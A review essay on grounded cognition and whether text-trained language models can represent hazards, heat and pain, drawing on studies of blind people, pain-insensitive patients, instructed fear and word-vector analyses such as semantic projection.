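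The psychologist Max Louwerse argued that words alone carry a lot of perceptual information. People are quicker to judge that "attic" and "basement" are related when "attic" appears above "basement" on a screen. This may be because they picture a house, but writers also tend to mention attics before basements, and Louwerse found that such word order helped to predict people's responses. He proposed that people often use patterns among words as a shortcut and use sensory simulation when a task requires more detail.

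Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, ask how far researchers can separate language from sensory experience if language already carries so much sensory information. Barsalou raised a related problem with latent semantic analysis, an early method that derived word vectors from the contexts in which words appear. He pointed out that words may occur together because the things they name are perceptually similar, so perception might explain why the method matched human judgements. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses word patterns to explain how people think, but the same overlap could help a text-trained model by giving its vectors a perceptual arrangement.

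Friedrich and colleagues report that mixed views are now the most widely accepted. They think earlier theories of grounded cognition specified too much too soon, and their minimalist account keeps only two mechanisms, simulation and metaphoric mapping. In metaphoric mapping, people reuse a concrete concept to think about an abstract one, as when a sad person is "feeling down". Someone who calls a risky investment "playing with fire" might therefore partly re-run an experience of fire to think about money. Friedrich and colleagues hope that starting with so few mechanisms will make theories easier to test and extend, though almost any sensory activity during thought would seem to fit their account.

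They also treat language models as a modern case of the symbol grounding problem. They argue that a person's concept of red includes the experience of red, whereas a model's concept lies somewhere between words such as "apple", "communist", "sunrise" and "wine". This is a good reason to think that the model lacks the experience, but its concept could still have a sensory arrangement, because the concept's position among other words could match the position of red among the colours.

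### The codebook argument

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, explain more precisely what text leaves out by comparing language to a codebook, a table that a sender and a receiver share so that a short code can stand for a long message. The word "fire" works like an entry number. It contains no heat or light, but it lets a listener look up an entry that her own senses have filled. These entries differ between people. In research they cite, a sample of 100 people had between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin", though each person assumed that others shared theirs.

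Text contains symbols for concepts and the relations among those symbols. Xie and Alanwar argue that a model can use these to learn which concepts are similar, how they are arranged and how they combine. It can't learn the content of the concepts in the same way, because that content is in the people who read the text. A model without sensors has to infer a concept's content from related concepts, much as people born blind learn about the appearance of animals from language.

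The argument explains how a model can give good advice about burns without having felt one, but the boundary between relations and contents is less clear than it seems. The series "lukewarm, hot, scalding" and "quiet, loud, deafening" both run from mild to painful, so the relations within each could be the same, and a model that learned only those relations couldn't tell heat from sound. But text also connects "scalding" with steam and skin, and "deafening" with sirens and ears. With enough such connections, there may be only one good way to match the model's states to human sensations. The model would then have enough information to identify which sensation belongs to "scalding", without having the sensation itself.

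Text can therefore fall short in two ways. It lacks some sensory details, such as exactly how an overheating plug smells, because few people write them down. More text could supply some of these details, but no amount of text can supply the sensory state itself. Missing details could lead a model to give bad advice about a strange smell in the kitchen, whereas lacking the sensory state might not affect its advice.

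### What the theories predict for a text-trained model

If concepts are amodal symbols, a machine could in principle have the same concepts as a person, because the symbols would function the same way in both, but if concepts are simulators, the machine would also need similar senses. Barsalou accepts this consequence. He thinks a computer with sensors could have perceptual concepts of its own, but they would be distinctly nonhuman if its sensors differed greatly from human senses.

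Correct answers about hazards don't show which of these theories is right. In a reply to Thomas Landauer, who helped develop latent semantic analysis, Barsalou said that amodal systems could probably mimic all human behaviour, but he doubted that word co-occurrence alone could support propositions or new combinations of ideas. Current language models, which do far more than count co-occurrences, handle both well. Their success weakens the case that a machine needs senses for these abilities, but it doesn't show whether people use simulations for them.

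Text-trained models don't fit the classical amodal view neatly either. Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper criticized neural networks, arguing that nothing guarantees that a network that can handle "John loves Mary" can also handle "Mary loves John". Current models rarely have trouble with simple pairs like this, so either training has produced something that works like symbols, or combining concepts doesn't require symbols. The models' vectors are also graded, so "hot" can lie between "lukewarm" and "scalding", whereas two classical symbols are either the same or different.

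Barsalou nonetheless classed many of the neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s as amodal. A network starts training with small random parameters, so two networks trained on the same data can have quite different internal states for the same input. But the relations among the states may still be the same. Suppose one model represents "ice" as (2, 0), "bathwater" as (1, 3) and "flame" as (5, 2), while another represents them as (0, 2), (−3, 1) and (−2, 5). Each word's vector differs between the models, but in both the distance is about 3.2 between ice and bathwater, 3.6 between ice and flame, and 4.1 between bathwater and flame. Rotating the first set of vectors by a quarter turn produces the second.

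One sign of an arbitrary code, according to Barsalou, is that its symbols for blue and green need not be more alike than its symbols for blue and red. A model trained on text could have vectors that are more alike for blue and green, even though its training began from random numbers. Calling the model "amodal" doesn't specify whether it does, so testing its representations requires more specific claims.

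### Structural correspondence, shared code and sensory reuse

*Structural correspondence* is a match between the relations among a model's states and the relations among sensations or perceived things. To test for it, a researcher could choose 20 words ranging from "icy" to "scalding" and ask people how different the two sensations in each pair of words feel. The researcher would then measure the distance between the model's vectors for the two words in each pair. If pairs that feel further apart also tend to have vectors that are further apart, and word frequency and other non-sensory properties don't explain the pattern, then the model would have some of the structure of felt temperature.

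Steering, which adds a direction to a model's internal state while it runs, could show whether the model uses this structure. If shifting the model's state for "warm" along a temperature direction made it warn that the water would burn, then changing the form of the state would have changed what it represents, as with Barsalou's simulated cup.

A text-trained model can meet this standard without sensors because structural correspondence concerns only relations, and writing contains many of the relations among temperatures. For example, people write that scalding water blisters skin, that warm water soothes it, and that hot tea has to cool before they can drink it.

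*Shared code* means using the same internal states for a word and for sensory input from the thing it names. In a model that takes both images and text, a researcher could fit a probe to separate photographs of fires from photographs of harmless scenes, then apply it without refitting to sentences about fires and harmless scenes. If the probe also separated the sentences, that would suggest that the model uses the same states for pictures and words, especially if disabling those states impaired its handling of both.

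A text-trained model can't have a shared code for fire, since it receives no sensory input from flames. If engineers connect it to an image system, the combined system may have one. If a very simple translation is enough to connect the two, their states probably had similar structures already. A model that receives a carbon monoxide detector's readings as text is a borderline case. The gas affects the model's input, but the signal arrives as words and numbers, much as it does for a householder who reads the detector's display.

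*Sensory reuse* occurs when only thinking or reading about a thing reactivates states that a perceptual system uses to perceive it. Barsalou calls this simulation. In people, good evidence would be that reading "scalding" activates neurons that respond to heat on the skin, and that disrupting those neurons makes the word harder to understand. The effect of disruption matters because Mahon and Caramazza would also expect the activation.

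According to Barsalou, a machine capable of sensory reuse would have to select part of a sensor's state, store it, and later recreate it in the sensor's own system in order to think. A robot might do this if reading "hot pan" put its heat-sensing circuits partly into the state that a hot pan causes, and it used that state to decide what to do. It would then also have a shared code, because the same states would respond to the words and to the pan. But a shared code doesn't imply sensory reuse in this strict sense, since words and sensory input might be combined only at a later stage of processing.

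A text-trained model has no states for sensing heat that it could re-run, so sensory reuse in the strict sense is impossible for it, however much people have written about fire. It does have states for reading the word "fire", and it can use them again when it processes its own output. On Barsalou's theory, people also perceive and can simulate words, so one might loosely say that the model simulates words. But the states it re-runs are responses to a written word rather than to fire.

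People can't re-run a perception of carbon monoxide either, only related experiences such as a headache or the sound of an alarm. If they can still have a good concept of the gas, then having a good concept of a hazard doesn't require re-running a perception of it.

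## How people represent hazards they have never sensed

Psychologists can test whether a good concept of a hazard requires direct experience of it by studying people who lack that experience. Some know a danger only from a warning, and others were born unable to feel pain or to see. If their concepts resemble other people's, then language and their remaining senses can make up for much of the missing experience.

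### Fear learned from a warning

In ordinary fear conditioning, an experimenter shows a participant a blue square, gives a mild shock to the wrist, and repeats this a few times. Soon the square alone makes the participant sweat slightly. Electrodes can detect the sweat because damp skin conducts electricity better.

In *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear*, Phelps and colleagues (2001) told volunteers that one stimulus meant a shock might come and another meant no shock would come, then scanned their brains without ever giving a shock. The left amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that contributes to emotional reactions, responded more to the threatening stimulus than to the safe one, and the size of this response correlated with the volunteers' skin response. The insula, a folded area of cortex, also became active, and Phelps and colleagues proposed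 that it conveys a representation of the fear to the amygdala.

A sentence can therefore prepare a person's body for harm. But the volunteers already knew what pain was like, and learned only that a particular stimulus might bring a shock. *Individual Differences in Spontaneous Expressive Suppression Predict Amygdala Responses to Fearful Stimuli* describes a later version of the procedure, in which the experimenters first found the strongest shock each participant could stand. They then announced between one and three shocks and delivered none. These participants had already felt a shock when they were warned of more.

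Instruction can also make people afraid of something that nobody has sensed. *Benefits of Implicit Regulation of Instructed Fear* gives the example of the Nian, a monster that, in a Chinese tale, devours people on the evening before the Spring Festival. Nobody has seen the Nian, yet people set off firecrackers to drive it away. Still, anyone who hears the tale has been bitten or scratched by something and has been afraid of the dark.

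The brain treats instruction and experience differently. Atlas and colleagues (2016), in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, showed people two images, one followed by a shock on 30% of trials and the other never followed by a shock, then swapped the images' roles three times. They told one group about each swap and left the other to discover it. The instructions changed learning in the striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, two areas involved in learning what to expect, but not in the amygdala. Other researchers have found activity patterns in the right amygdala that distinguish threats a person has experienced from threats known only through instructions.

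People can also know about a threat without reacting to it physically. *Words as cultivators of others minds* notes that people with damage to the amygdala fail to acquire the conditioned skin response. In 1995 Antoine Bechara and colleagues described a patient with damage to both amygdalas who could say which colours came before a blast from a loud horn, yet showed no conditioned skin response to those colours. A text-trained model has no body, so it could at most be in a similar position, with facts about a hazard but no physical reaction to it.

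### Judging pain without having felt it

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, have felt little or no pain from injuries. If understanding someone else's pain requires partly re-creating one's own experience of pain, they should be bad at it.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger and colleagues (2006) compared patients with congenital insensitivity to pain to people who feel pain normally. The two groups gave similar pain ratings to imaginary situations described in words, and they were about equally likely to infer pain from facial expressions. But the patients gave lower and more variable ratings to video clips of painful events in which nobody winced or cried out, and the clips upset them less. Patients with more emotional empathy judged the pain to be greater, a correlation the other group did not show.

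The patients may have done better with verbal descriptions because people often talk about which injuries hurt. A patient who hears "he shut his finger in the car door" can draw on years of hearing how people react to such accidents. A silent clip of the same accident shows only a door and a finger, and the patient has no memory of similar pain to help judge it. If this explanation is right, a purely verbal test can make someone's concept of a hazard look more complete than it is. Written questions could do the same for a text-trained model, since they resemble the task on which the patients did well.

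Danziger and two colleagues followed this with a brain-imaging experiment in 2009, with 13 patients and 13 controls. They focused on the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, which earlier researchers had found to be active both when people are in pain and when they see others in pain. According to Zaki et al. (2007), researchers have often treated this overlap as evidence that empathy depends on representations shared between one's own pain and other people's. Danziger and colleagues expected weaker responses in the patients, according to a passage from their paper that ShockMD quotes in *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009). However, *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, reports that observed pain activated both regions in both groups.

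The patients could hardly have been re-running a pain they had never felt, so activity in these regions isn't good evidence of re-running pain. The two groups may still have reached their judgements in different ways. Only the patients showed a correlation between empathy scores and activity in midline brain areas that people use to take another person's perspective. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that the researchers suggested the patients were compensating for being unable to simulate the sensory side of pain. On this account, the controls simulated the pain while the patients inferred it, which would also explain why patients with less empathy gave lower ratings.

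Even a good verbal understanding of pain doesn't fully replace feeling it. People who can't feel pain face a higher risk of injury and, in some cases, of early death. A patient may know that a hot pan burns but leave her hand on one because she is looking away and feels no pain.

### What blind people know about appearance

John Locke thought that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might suppose that "yellow" was a texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, investigated what blind people learn about how animals look. Their experiment concerns animals rather than hazards, but it shows in unusual detail what a person can learn without the relevant sense.

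The study mainly compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults. Participants sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each of the 435 possible pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. The correlation was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour, where 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs in the same order.

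Blind participants also knew a good deal about size. Fifteen of the 20 judged elephants bigger than rhinos, compared with 19 of the sighted participants. The blind participants were less reliable on finer distinctions, and only the sighted group consistently judged bears larger than cows.

Blind participants' mistakes suggest that they inferred what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Half of them said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked to pick the odd shape out of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, most chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Most sighted participants chose the parrot, which lacks the long neck and long legs of the other two. Reasoning from kinds sometimes gave blind participants the better answer. Sharks have scales, though they are too fine to see easily, and 55% of blind participants said so, against 20% of sighted participants.

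Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not its colour. Blind and sighted participants agreed least about colour, which Kim and colleagues took as evidence against the rival idea that blind people remember descriptions they have heard from sighted people. They argued that colour would then be the easiest property to learn, because sighted participants described their colour piles in one or two words and mostly agreed on them, whereas their descriptions of shapes were long and varied.

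### Word statistics or inference

Two teams replied to Kim and colleagues that same year. Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, pointed out that a property can be easy to describe without people often describing it. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the 30 animals. For 23 of them, speakers most often mentioned an atypical colour. "White elephant", for example, was more common than "gray elephant". Only a quarter of all the colour descriptions were typical. A blind person who learned from such talk would get colours wrong, as the blind participants in Kim and colleagues' study did.

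A good objection to the argument from colour, which also applies to hazards, is that text can be least explicit about the most familiar facts. People may seldom write that a lit stove is hot, because every reader knows it, and more often write about a stove that somebody wrongly thought was off. A learner who relied on raw frequency could therefore be misled.

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan gave a different reply in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*. They used programs that learn word vectors by predicting nearby words and have no separate machinery for inference. To see what the vectors implied about a shark's skin, for example, they compared how close "shark" was to "skin", "scales", "fur" and "feathers". The similarities between animals correlated with people's judgements of shape, texture and colour. The vectors captured colour much less well than shape, and the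 blind participants' knowledge had shown the same pattern. The vectors also contained much of the animals' taxonomy, so even if blind people infer feathers from the category "bird", they might have learned which animals are birds from patterns in language.

In their response, *Inference is key to learning appearance from language*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) agreed that language was probably a key source of knowledge about appearance and disputed only how people learn from it. On every property, blind and sighted participants agreed with each other more than with the word vectors. The vectors also produced errors that people never made, such as giving goldfish feathers. A person who knows that a goldfish is a fish has a reason to rule out feathers, whereas a word vector only places "goldfish" nearer to some words than to others, and may place it too near "feathers".

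The exchange leaves a fairly strong case that blind people use inference, because word patterns alone don't readily explain why they would pick the giraffe. But Ostarek and colleagues are right that inference and description depend on each other, since someone has to learn that an ostrich is a bird before inferring anything from it. The errors of those early word vectors are weak evidence about current language models, which use context far more and would be very unlikely to say that a goldfish has feathers.

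Later work strengthened the case for inference by asking about properties that have a reason behind them. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* describes a 2021 experiment in which Kim and other colleagues asked how likely two things of the same kind are to share a colour. Blind and sighted people gave similar answers, and both groups expected more consistency from fire trucks and stop signs than from trousers or books. The blind participants' mistakes about particular colours were often sensible too. Some said that polar bears are black to absorb heat in the cold, and although the bears' fur is white, their skin is black.

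Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), applied the same idea to 60 manufactured objects. They asked 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults how many colours each object was likely to have. Having many colours helps half of the objects do their job, such as a fairy tale book, but not the other half, such as an instruction manual or a packet of mild painkillers. Blind people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them, and blind participants explained their answers by the purposes colours serve, such as catching a child's attention.

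The researchers also gave the task to GPT-4, whose estimates correlated with each group's at about 0.5. It too estimated more colours for objects that benefit from them, though a few of its answers, such as one about scrapbooking tape, were far from any human group's. It began its explanation of the instruction manual estimate with "Most I've seen", which shows how little a verbal explanation reveals about where an answer came from. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model reasons about purposes as people do or relies on memory of vast amounts of text.

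They describe the version they used as trained only on text. If its training also included images, as Coelho Mollo and Millière believe GPT-4's did, the result is weaker evidence about what a model can learn from text alone. The blind participants' results don't depend on how the model was trained.

### Brain responses to words for pain and action

Supporters of simulation can accept that people learn a lot from language and still hold that people who have had the relevant experience normally understand words by re-running that experience. Their best-known evidence comes from brain imaging. In 2004 Olaf Hauk and colleagues had volunteers silently read action words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick" in a scanner. Words for actions of the face, arm and leg activated different parts of the motor system, in or near the areas that were active when the same volunteers moved their tongue, fingers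 or feet.

In 2010 Maria Richter and colleagues ran a similar study with words for pain. They compared these with other negative words, neutral words and positive words, both while volunteers imagined a situation that fitted the word and while another task distracted them. The pain words affected activity in parts of the brain network involved in processing real pain, and the pattern depended on the task. Without the comparison with other negative words, the effect could have been simply a response to something unpleasant.

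Neither result answers Mahon and Caramazza's objection, since a reader might understand "kick" first and only then picture a kick. Functional imaging is too slow to show which comes first, because it tracks blood flow, which changes over seconds, while a person understands a familiar word in a fraction of a second. Methods with better timing can show that motor activity starts early, but early activity could still be a by-product. Friedrich and colleagues, who favour grounded cognition, concede that such findings show little more than a correlation between a brain state and behaviour.

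Brain responses to pain words are also hard to interpret because the pain network includes areas involved in attention and emotion. The pain-insensitive patients in the 2009 experiment showed responses to other people's pain in two of the main ones. A response to the word "burning" in those areas might therefore reflect concern about harm rather than a faint sensation of burning.

Researchers have to interfere with a brain area to find out whether it contributes to understanding. In 2005 Friedemann Pulvermüller and his colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the arm and leg areas of volunteers' motor cortex. Stimulating the arm area made people quicker to recognise words for arm actions than words for leg actions, such as "kick", and stimulating the leg area did the reverse. This is better evidence than imaging, because changing activity in the motor cortex changed people's responses. But the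 task only required people to tell real words from invented ones, and the pulses made a small difference to their speed without making anyone lose a word's meaning.

A related effect has failed to replicate. In 2013 Shebani and Pulvermüller reported that people remembered arm words less well while tapping with their hands, and leg words less well while tapping with their feet. In 2022 Montero-Melis and three colleagues published a larger replication, with the analysis planned in advance, and found no such pattern.

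People who have lacked a sense since birth provide another kind of causal test, and *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* discusses congenital blindness as one example. Lewis and colleagues cite a result in which blind and sighted people's judgements of the meanings of words like "twinkle" and "sparkle" correlated at 0.90. If understanding "red" or "sparkle" required re-running a visual experience, people who had never had one should have serious gaps in their grasp of these words. Danziger's patients similarly rated verbal descriptions of pain as other people did, though they had no pain of their own to re-run. Trott interprets the evidence as showing that simulation does happen during comprehension, but considers the case that it is necessary weaker.

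This counts against the strongest version of simulation theory, which holds that a concept can only consist of re-run experiences of the thing it represents. People who can see and feel pain may still simulate those experiences, and the patients and blind participants may have simulated other ones. A blind person might understand "flash" partly through a sudden noise, and someone who can't feel pain might understand "agony" partly through fear, nausea or grief.

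### Losing one sense and having none

Recent experiments with blind people support the idea that other senses partly make up for a missing one. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), people blind since early in life rated how strongly words brought each of six senses to mind, and touch partly replaced vision in their ratings. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* (2025) asked blind and sighted people to express concepts through silent gestures. Blind participants gestured relatively less often for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but the groups did not differ for objects that people do handle. Blind people learn much of what they know about an object like a banana by handling it.

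Locke thought that a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour, because the person already knew shape through touch. Kim and colleagues couldn't fully rule out this explanation for their own results. On this view, a blind person understands the word "round" as well as a sighted person does, and the blind participants did well on shape partly because they had spent years touching things. A text-trained model has never touched anything, so their success doesn't guarantee that a model could learn shape from text.

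For facts that somebody has written down, a model may well do better than a person who lacks the relevant sense. It can learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and so could pick up rare descriptions that a blind person never hears. Hauptman and colleagues mention that GPT-4 gives pink as the colour of axolotls, whereas in earlier research only half of blind participants called bananas yellow.

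Trott warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable, mainly because each of the human cases removes only one source of experience. Danziger's patients could see blood, hear a scream and worry about losing a finger. The volunteers who waited for a shock had been hurt before and expected to be hurt again. People who refer to uranium without having encountered it also lack only one kind of experience, and managing without one kind doesn't show that anyone could manage without all of them.

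The human evidence therefore makes it plausible that a text-trained model could represent a hazard well from verbal descriptions, including how badly it hurts and what to do about it. A cook who cannot feel pain can also know all this about boiling water, but she has a hand to protect from serious burns, and the model has nothing comparable.

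## What word vectors encode about danger, heat and pain

Word vectors are made from text alone. This makes them a more direct test of how much human knowledge of hazards is present in patterns of word use than studies of blind people or people who can't feel pain, who still have other senses to rely on. The best-known methods, Word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), give each word a single vector based on the words that tend to occur near it.

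### A line from safe to dangerous

The distance between two word vectors reflects how closely related the words are overall, but people can compare things in many ways. They judge dolphins and alligators to be similar in size but very different in danger, and a single distance can't represent both judgements. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, address this with a method they call semantic projection. They draw a line through the vector space from one end of a scale to the other and measure where each word falls along it.

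For danger, they chose "dangerous", "deadly" and "threatening" for one end of the line and "safe", "harmless" and "calm" for the other. They subtracted each safe vector from each dangerous vector and averaged the nine differences. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the dangerous vectors and b₁, b₂ and b₃ the safe ones, the danger direction is

d = (1/9) Σᵢ Σⱼ (aᵢ − bⱼ)

which is the same as the average of the dangerous vectors minus the average of the safe ones. A word with vector w then has the danger score

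score(w) = w · d

This invented example uses three numbers per word and only one word at each end of the scale. If "dangerous" is (4, 1, 2) and "safe" is (0, 1, −1), then the danger direction d is (4, 0, 3). If "alligator" is (3, 5, 2) and "dolphin" is (1, 5, 0), their danger scores are 18 and 4. On a size direction of (0, 2, 0), both animals score 10, so the same two vectors can be far apart in danger but equal in size.

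The subtraction is essential. "Dangerous" and "safe" both come up in discussions of roads, medicines and neighbourhoods, so their vectors have a lot in common (the middle 1 in the example), which the subtraction removes. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of each scale, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.06, compared with 0.47 for the full method.

Semantic projection also differs from a probe because the researcher chooses only the words at the two ends of the direction and does not fit it to human ratings. A good match with people's judgements is therefore unlikely to come from a flexible function finding a combination of vector values that happens to predict them.

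Grand and colleagues tested 52 category-feature pairs, such as animals by danger or cities by cost. They used 300-dimensional GloVe vectors trained on about 42 billion tokens of web text. For each pair, 25 people rated every item on a sliding scale, whose ends were labeled with the same words the researchers had used to define the direction. The table gives the correlations between the projections and the average ratings for danger and for some features that people can sense.

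| Feature | Correlation by category |
|---|---|
| Danger | weather 0.79, mythological creatures 0.72, cities 0.71, animals 0.60, professions 0.45, sports 0.38 |
| Wetness | animals 0.79, weather 0.51 |
| Size | mythological creatures 0.70, animals 0.67, US states 0.35, cities 0.14 |
| Temperature | US states 0.57, weather 0.47 |
| Weight | animals 0.07 |
| Loudness | animals −0.08 |

Danger was one of the most reliable features, with a statistically significant correlation in all six categories. The projection matched human judgments of which was more dangerous for 80% of pairs of weather types, but for only 63% of pairs of sports, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

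Extreme items, such as things that text makes clear are deadly, account for only part of these correlations. Grand and colleagues removed the ten items that people had rated most extremely from each of the 32 experiments with significant results, and the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47. People also agreed with each other slightly less about the remaining items, which could explain some of the drop.

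### Why danger might be easy to recover

The result for mythological creatures is the most revealing, because raters knew how dangerous each creature was from stories, and the vectors were trained on text containing such stories. Cities are similar, since most people know the reputation of far more cities than they have visited. In both cases the vectors match a judgement that people learned mainly from words, so the match can't show that the vectors have recovered anything sensory.

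Weather is different because everyone has felt it. But people also write about weather largely to warn each other, and forecasters use words like "calm" and "threatening" for the sky, so this line may fit weather unusually well.

Danger seems easy to recover from text because people have a strong reason to mention it. Grand and colleagues similarly propose that word vectors capture some features less well because people describe those kinds of experience inconsistently or seldom write about them.

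The danger direction may also be partly a direction for unpleasantness, since "deadly" is a much nastier word than "calm". People can separate the two. In ratings that Jeffrey Binder and colleagues published in 2016, on a scale from 0 to 6, "dog" scored 2.8 for harm but only 0.7 for unpleasantness. A good test would use things that are equally unpleasant but differ in danger, or the reverse. A model that had learned only unpleasantness might rank a blocked drain, which smells awful but rarely hurts anyone, as more dangerous than carbon monoxide, which has no smell but kills people. Grand and colleagues' categories didn't include poisons or household hazards, so their results don't show how the vectors would rank these two.

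### Why weight and loudness failed

The poor result for animal weight is odd because the projection for animal size worked well. Large animals are usually heavy, so vectors that contain size also contain most of the information needed to estimate weight. The problem is more likely the line between "heavy" and "light". These words often describe traffic, rain, meals and colours, so the difference between their vectors may have little to do with physical weight. The same could be true of "loud" and "quiet". A failed projection shows that one line doesn't track a property, but the vectors may still contain that property in another form.

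The temperature correlation of 0.57 for US states means that the vectors roughly separate hot states from cold ones, which is information an atlas contains. It doesn't show that the vectors order felt temperatures from lukewarm to scalding, because no state's climate is scalding.

### Predicting which senses a word involves

Other researchers have tried to predict sensory ratings directly. Their main English resource is the Lancaster sensorimotor norms, by Dermot Lynott and colleagues. *Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026) reports that the norms average ratings from 3,500 people for 39,707 English words. The raters scored from 0 to 5 how strongly they experience what a word names through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and interoception (sensations from inside the body). They also rated how much it involves actions of the hand and arm, the foot and leg, the head, the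 torso, and the mouth and throat.

These ratings show which senses a word involves, but not what the sensation is like. The instructions for a Chinese version of the norms group temperature, pain and texture under touch. "Scalding" and "icy" could therefore get the same high rating for touch, and a program that predicted every rating perfectly could still fail to distinguish heat from cold.

In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected the Chinese ratings and then predicted them from word vectors that Tencent had trained on web pages and news. They avoided large language models because these may have been trained on images or on the ratings being predicted. For each of the eleven scales, they fitted a linear function to most of the words and tested it on the rest, repeating this until they had a prediction for all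 2,859 words with vectors.

The average rank correlation with human ratings, which compares only how the words are ranked, was 0.62. The correlation was highest for sight (0.78) and lowest for taste (0.39), with hearing near the top and smell near the bottom. For "breakfast", the functions' prediction for sight was close (3.3, against a human rating of 3.6), but their predictions for taste (3.0, against 4.5) and smell (2.3, against 3.9) were much too low.

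Gupta and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They used vectors from word2vec, GloVe and BERT, an early language model, to predict the Lancaster norms for 34,110 English words and phrases. Prediction errors were smallest for taste and smell and largest for sight and hearing. They concluded that patterns of word use capture taste and smell well.

The two studies measured success differently, which probably explains most of the conflict. In the Chinese norms, more than 80% of words scored below 1 for taste and for smell. If English is similar, a program that guessed a value near zero for every word would make small errors on taste without using any information about it. A rank correlation can instead understate how good the predictions are, because it also depends on the order of the words that have no taste. Whether "justice" ranks above "Tuesday" for taste is mostly chance, and thousands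 of such comparisons can lower the correlation even if the predictions separate food from everything else.

The words that matter for hazards are the few that name things with strong smells, such as "ammonia", "smoke" and "gas leak". A more useful test would use only these kinds of words and check whether the predictions rank them correctly by strength of smell. Even this test would cover only how strong a smell is, not whether it is sharp like ammonia or sweet like antifreeze.

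Gupta and colleagues rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and compared their neural networks' predictions with a baseline that gave every word the average rating. The mean squared error was 0.028 for the baseline and about 0.016 for the networks. On the original scale from 0 to 5, the typical error fell from about 0.8 points to about 0.6. The vectors carry sensory information, but an error of 0.6 points is large on scales where many ratings are below 1.

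Some of that information may come from spelling. Gupta and colleagues used their program to choose invented words that it associated with a particular sense, such as "crilollering" for hearing, and asked 281 students which words they would connect with that sense. The program's ratings correlated with the students' choices at 0.69 for hearing and 0.73 for interoception, but showed no significant correlation for touch or smell. Because the words were invented, the program must have relied on their resemblance to real words. People may do the same, but spelling is a different source of knowledge from descriptions of what things sound like.

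### Pain, temperature and harm

The ratings by Binder and colleagues relate more directly to hazards because their 65 attributes include pain, temperature, harm and fear. The researchers chose each attribute because neuroscientists have linked it to a specialised kind of processing in the brain. The ratings cover 535 words and measure how strongly people associate each word with each attribute, so "fire" and "ice" could both score highly for temperature.

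Utsumi (2018), in *A Neurobiologically Motivated Analysis of Distributional Semantic Models*, fitted functions that predict all 65 attributes from a word's vector, leaving out one word at a time and then predicting its attributes. With the best vectors, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.63. Correlations were generally highest, above 0.7, for attributes related to causes, thinking, social life and attention. They were lower for most sensory attributes, except shape, texture and sound. The group that contains touch, temperature, texture, weight and pain ranked fifth of the 14 groups, and taste ranked last.

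In *Decoding Word Embeddings with Brain-Based Semantic Features*, Chersoni, Santus and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with ten kinds of vector and got higher average correlations, between 0.69 and 0.77. The vectors again predicted attributes related to causes, thinking and social life best, this time along with taste. They also predicted emotional attributes fairly well, which Utsumi had found hard to do, and predicted negative emotions better than positive ones. Chersoni and colleagues relate the better results for negative emotions to earlier reports that people express negative moods more often in online text. They suspect that their correlations were higher overall because they used different training text.

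Both papers show the results for single attributes only as shades on a colour chart, so they give no figures for pain, temperature or harm. The results for groups of attributes support the conclusion that vectors encode causes and consequences more reliably than most sensations. This suits warnings, which usually concern what a thing will do to you. For example, a warning that carbon monoxide starves the body of oxygen describes a consequence, and it omits no sensation of the gas because there is none.

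There is also some evidence that the predicted temperature ratings carry the right sort of information. Chersoni and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise cooking verbs from their predicted attributes alone. It relied most on taste, then temperature, then smell, which is what a person might choose.

However, the variety of the 535 words may inflate these correlations. Chersoni and colleagues report that their vectors generally predict loudness very well, yet the projection by Grand and colleagues failed completely on the loudness of animals. One reason may be that a fitted function can find information that a line between two opposites misses. Another may be that the Binder words include musical instruments, vehicles, plants and abstract ideas, so a function could score well by rating instruments above plants, even if it couldn't distinguish loud animals from quiet ones. Similarly,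 a function could predict pain well by separating weapons and injuries from furniture, even if it couldn't predict whether a burn hurts more than a bruise, which is the kind of finer comparison that safety advice often depends on.

### Structure that nothing uses

The danger results show structural correspondence, since the order of words along the line partly matches how people rank things by danger. But people can judge danger without sensing it. Chen and colleagues made a broader comparison that is closer to the senses. They treated each word's eleven ratings as a point in space and measured the distance between every pair of words, first for the human ratings and then for the predicted ones. The two sets of distances had a rank correlation of 0.54.

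That is a substantial match, but the researchers had already fitted the predictions to human ratings. Fitting selects the parts of the vectors that match the ratings and ignores the rest, so the result doesn't show that the vectors themselves have a sensory arrangement. Semantic projection avoids this problem but tests only one property at a time. None of these studies applied either method to a series such as "lukewarm", "hot" and "scalding".

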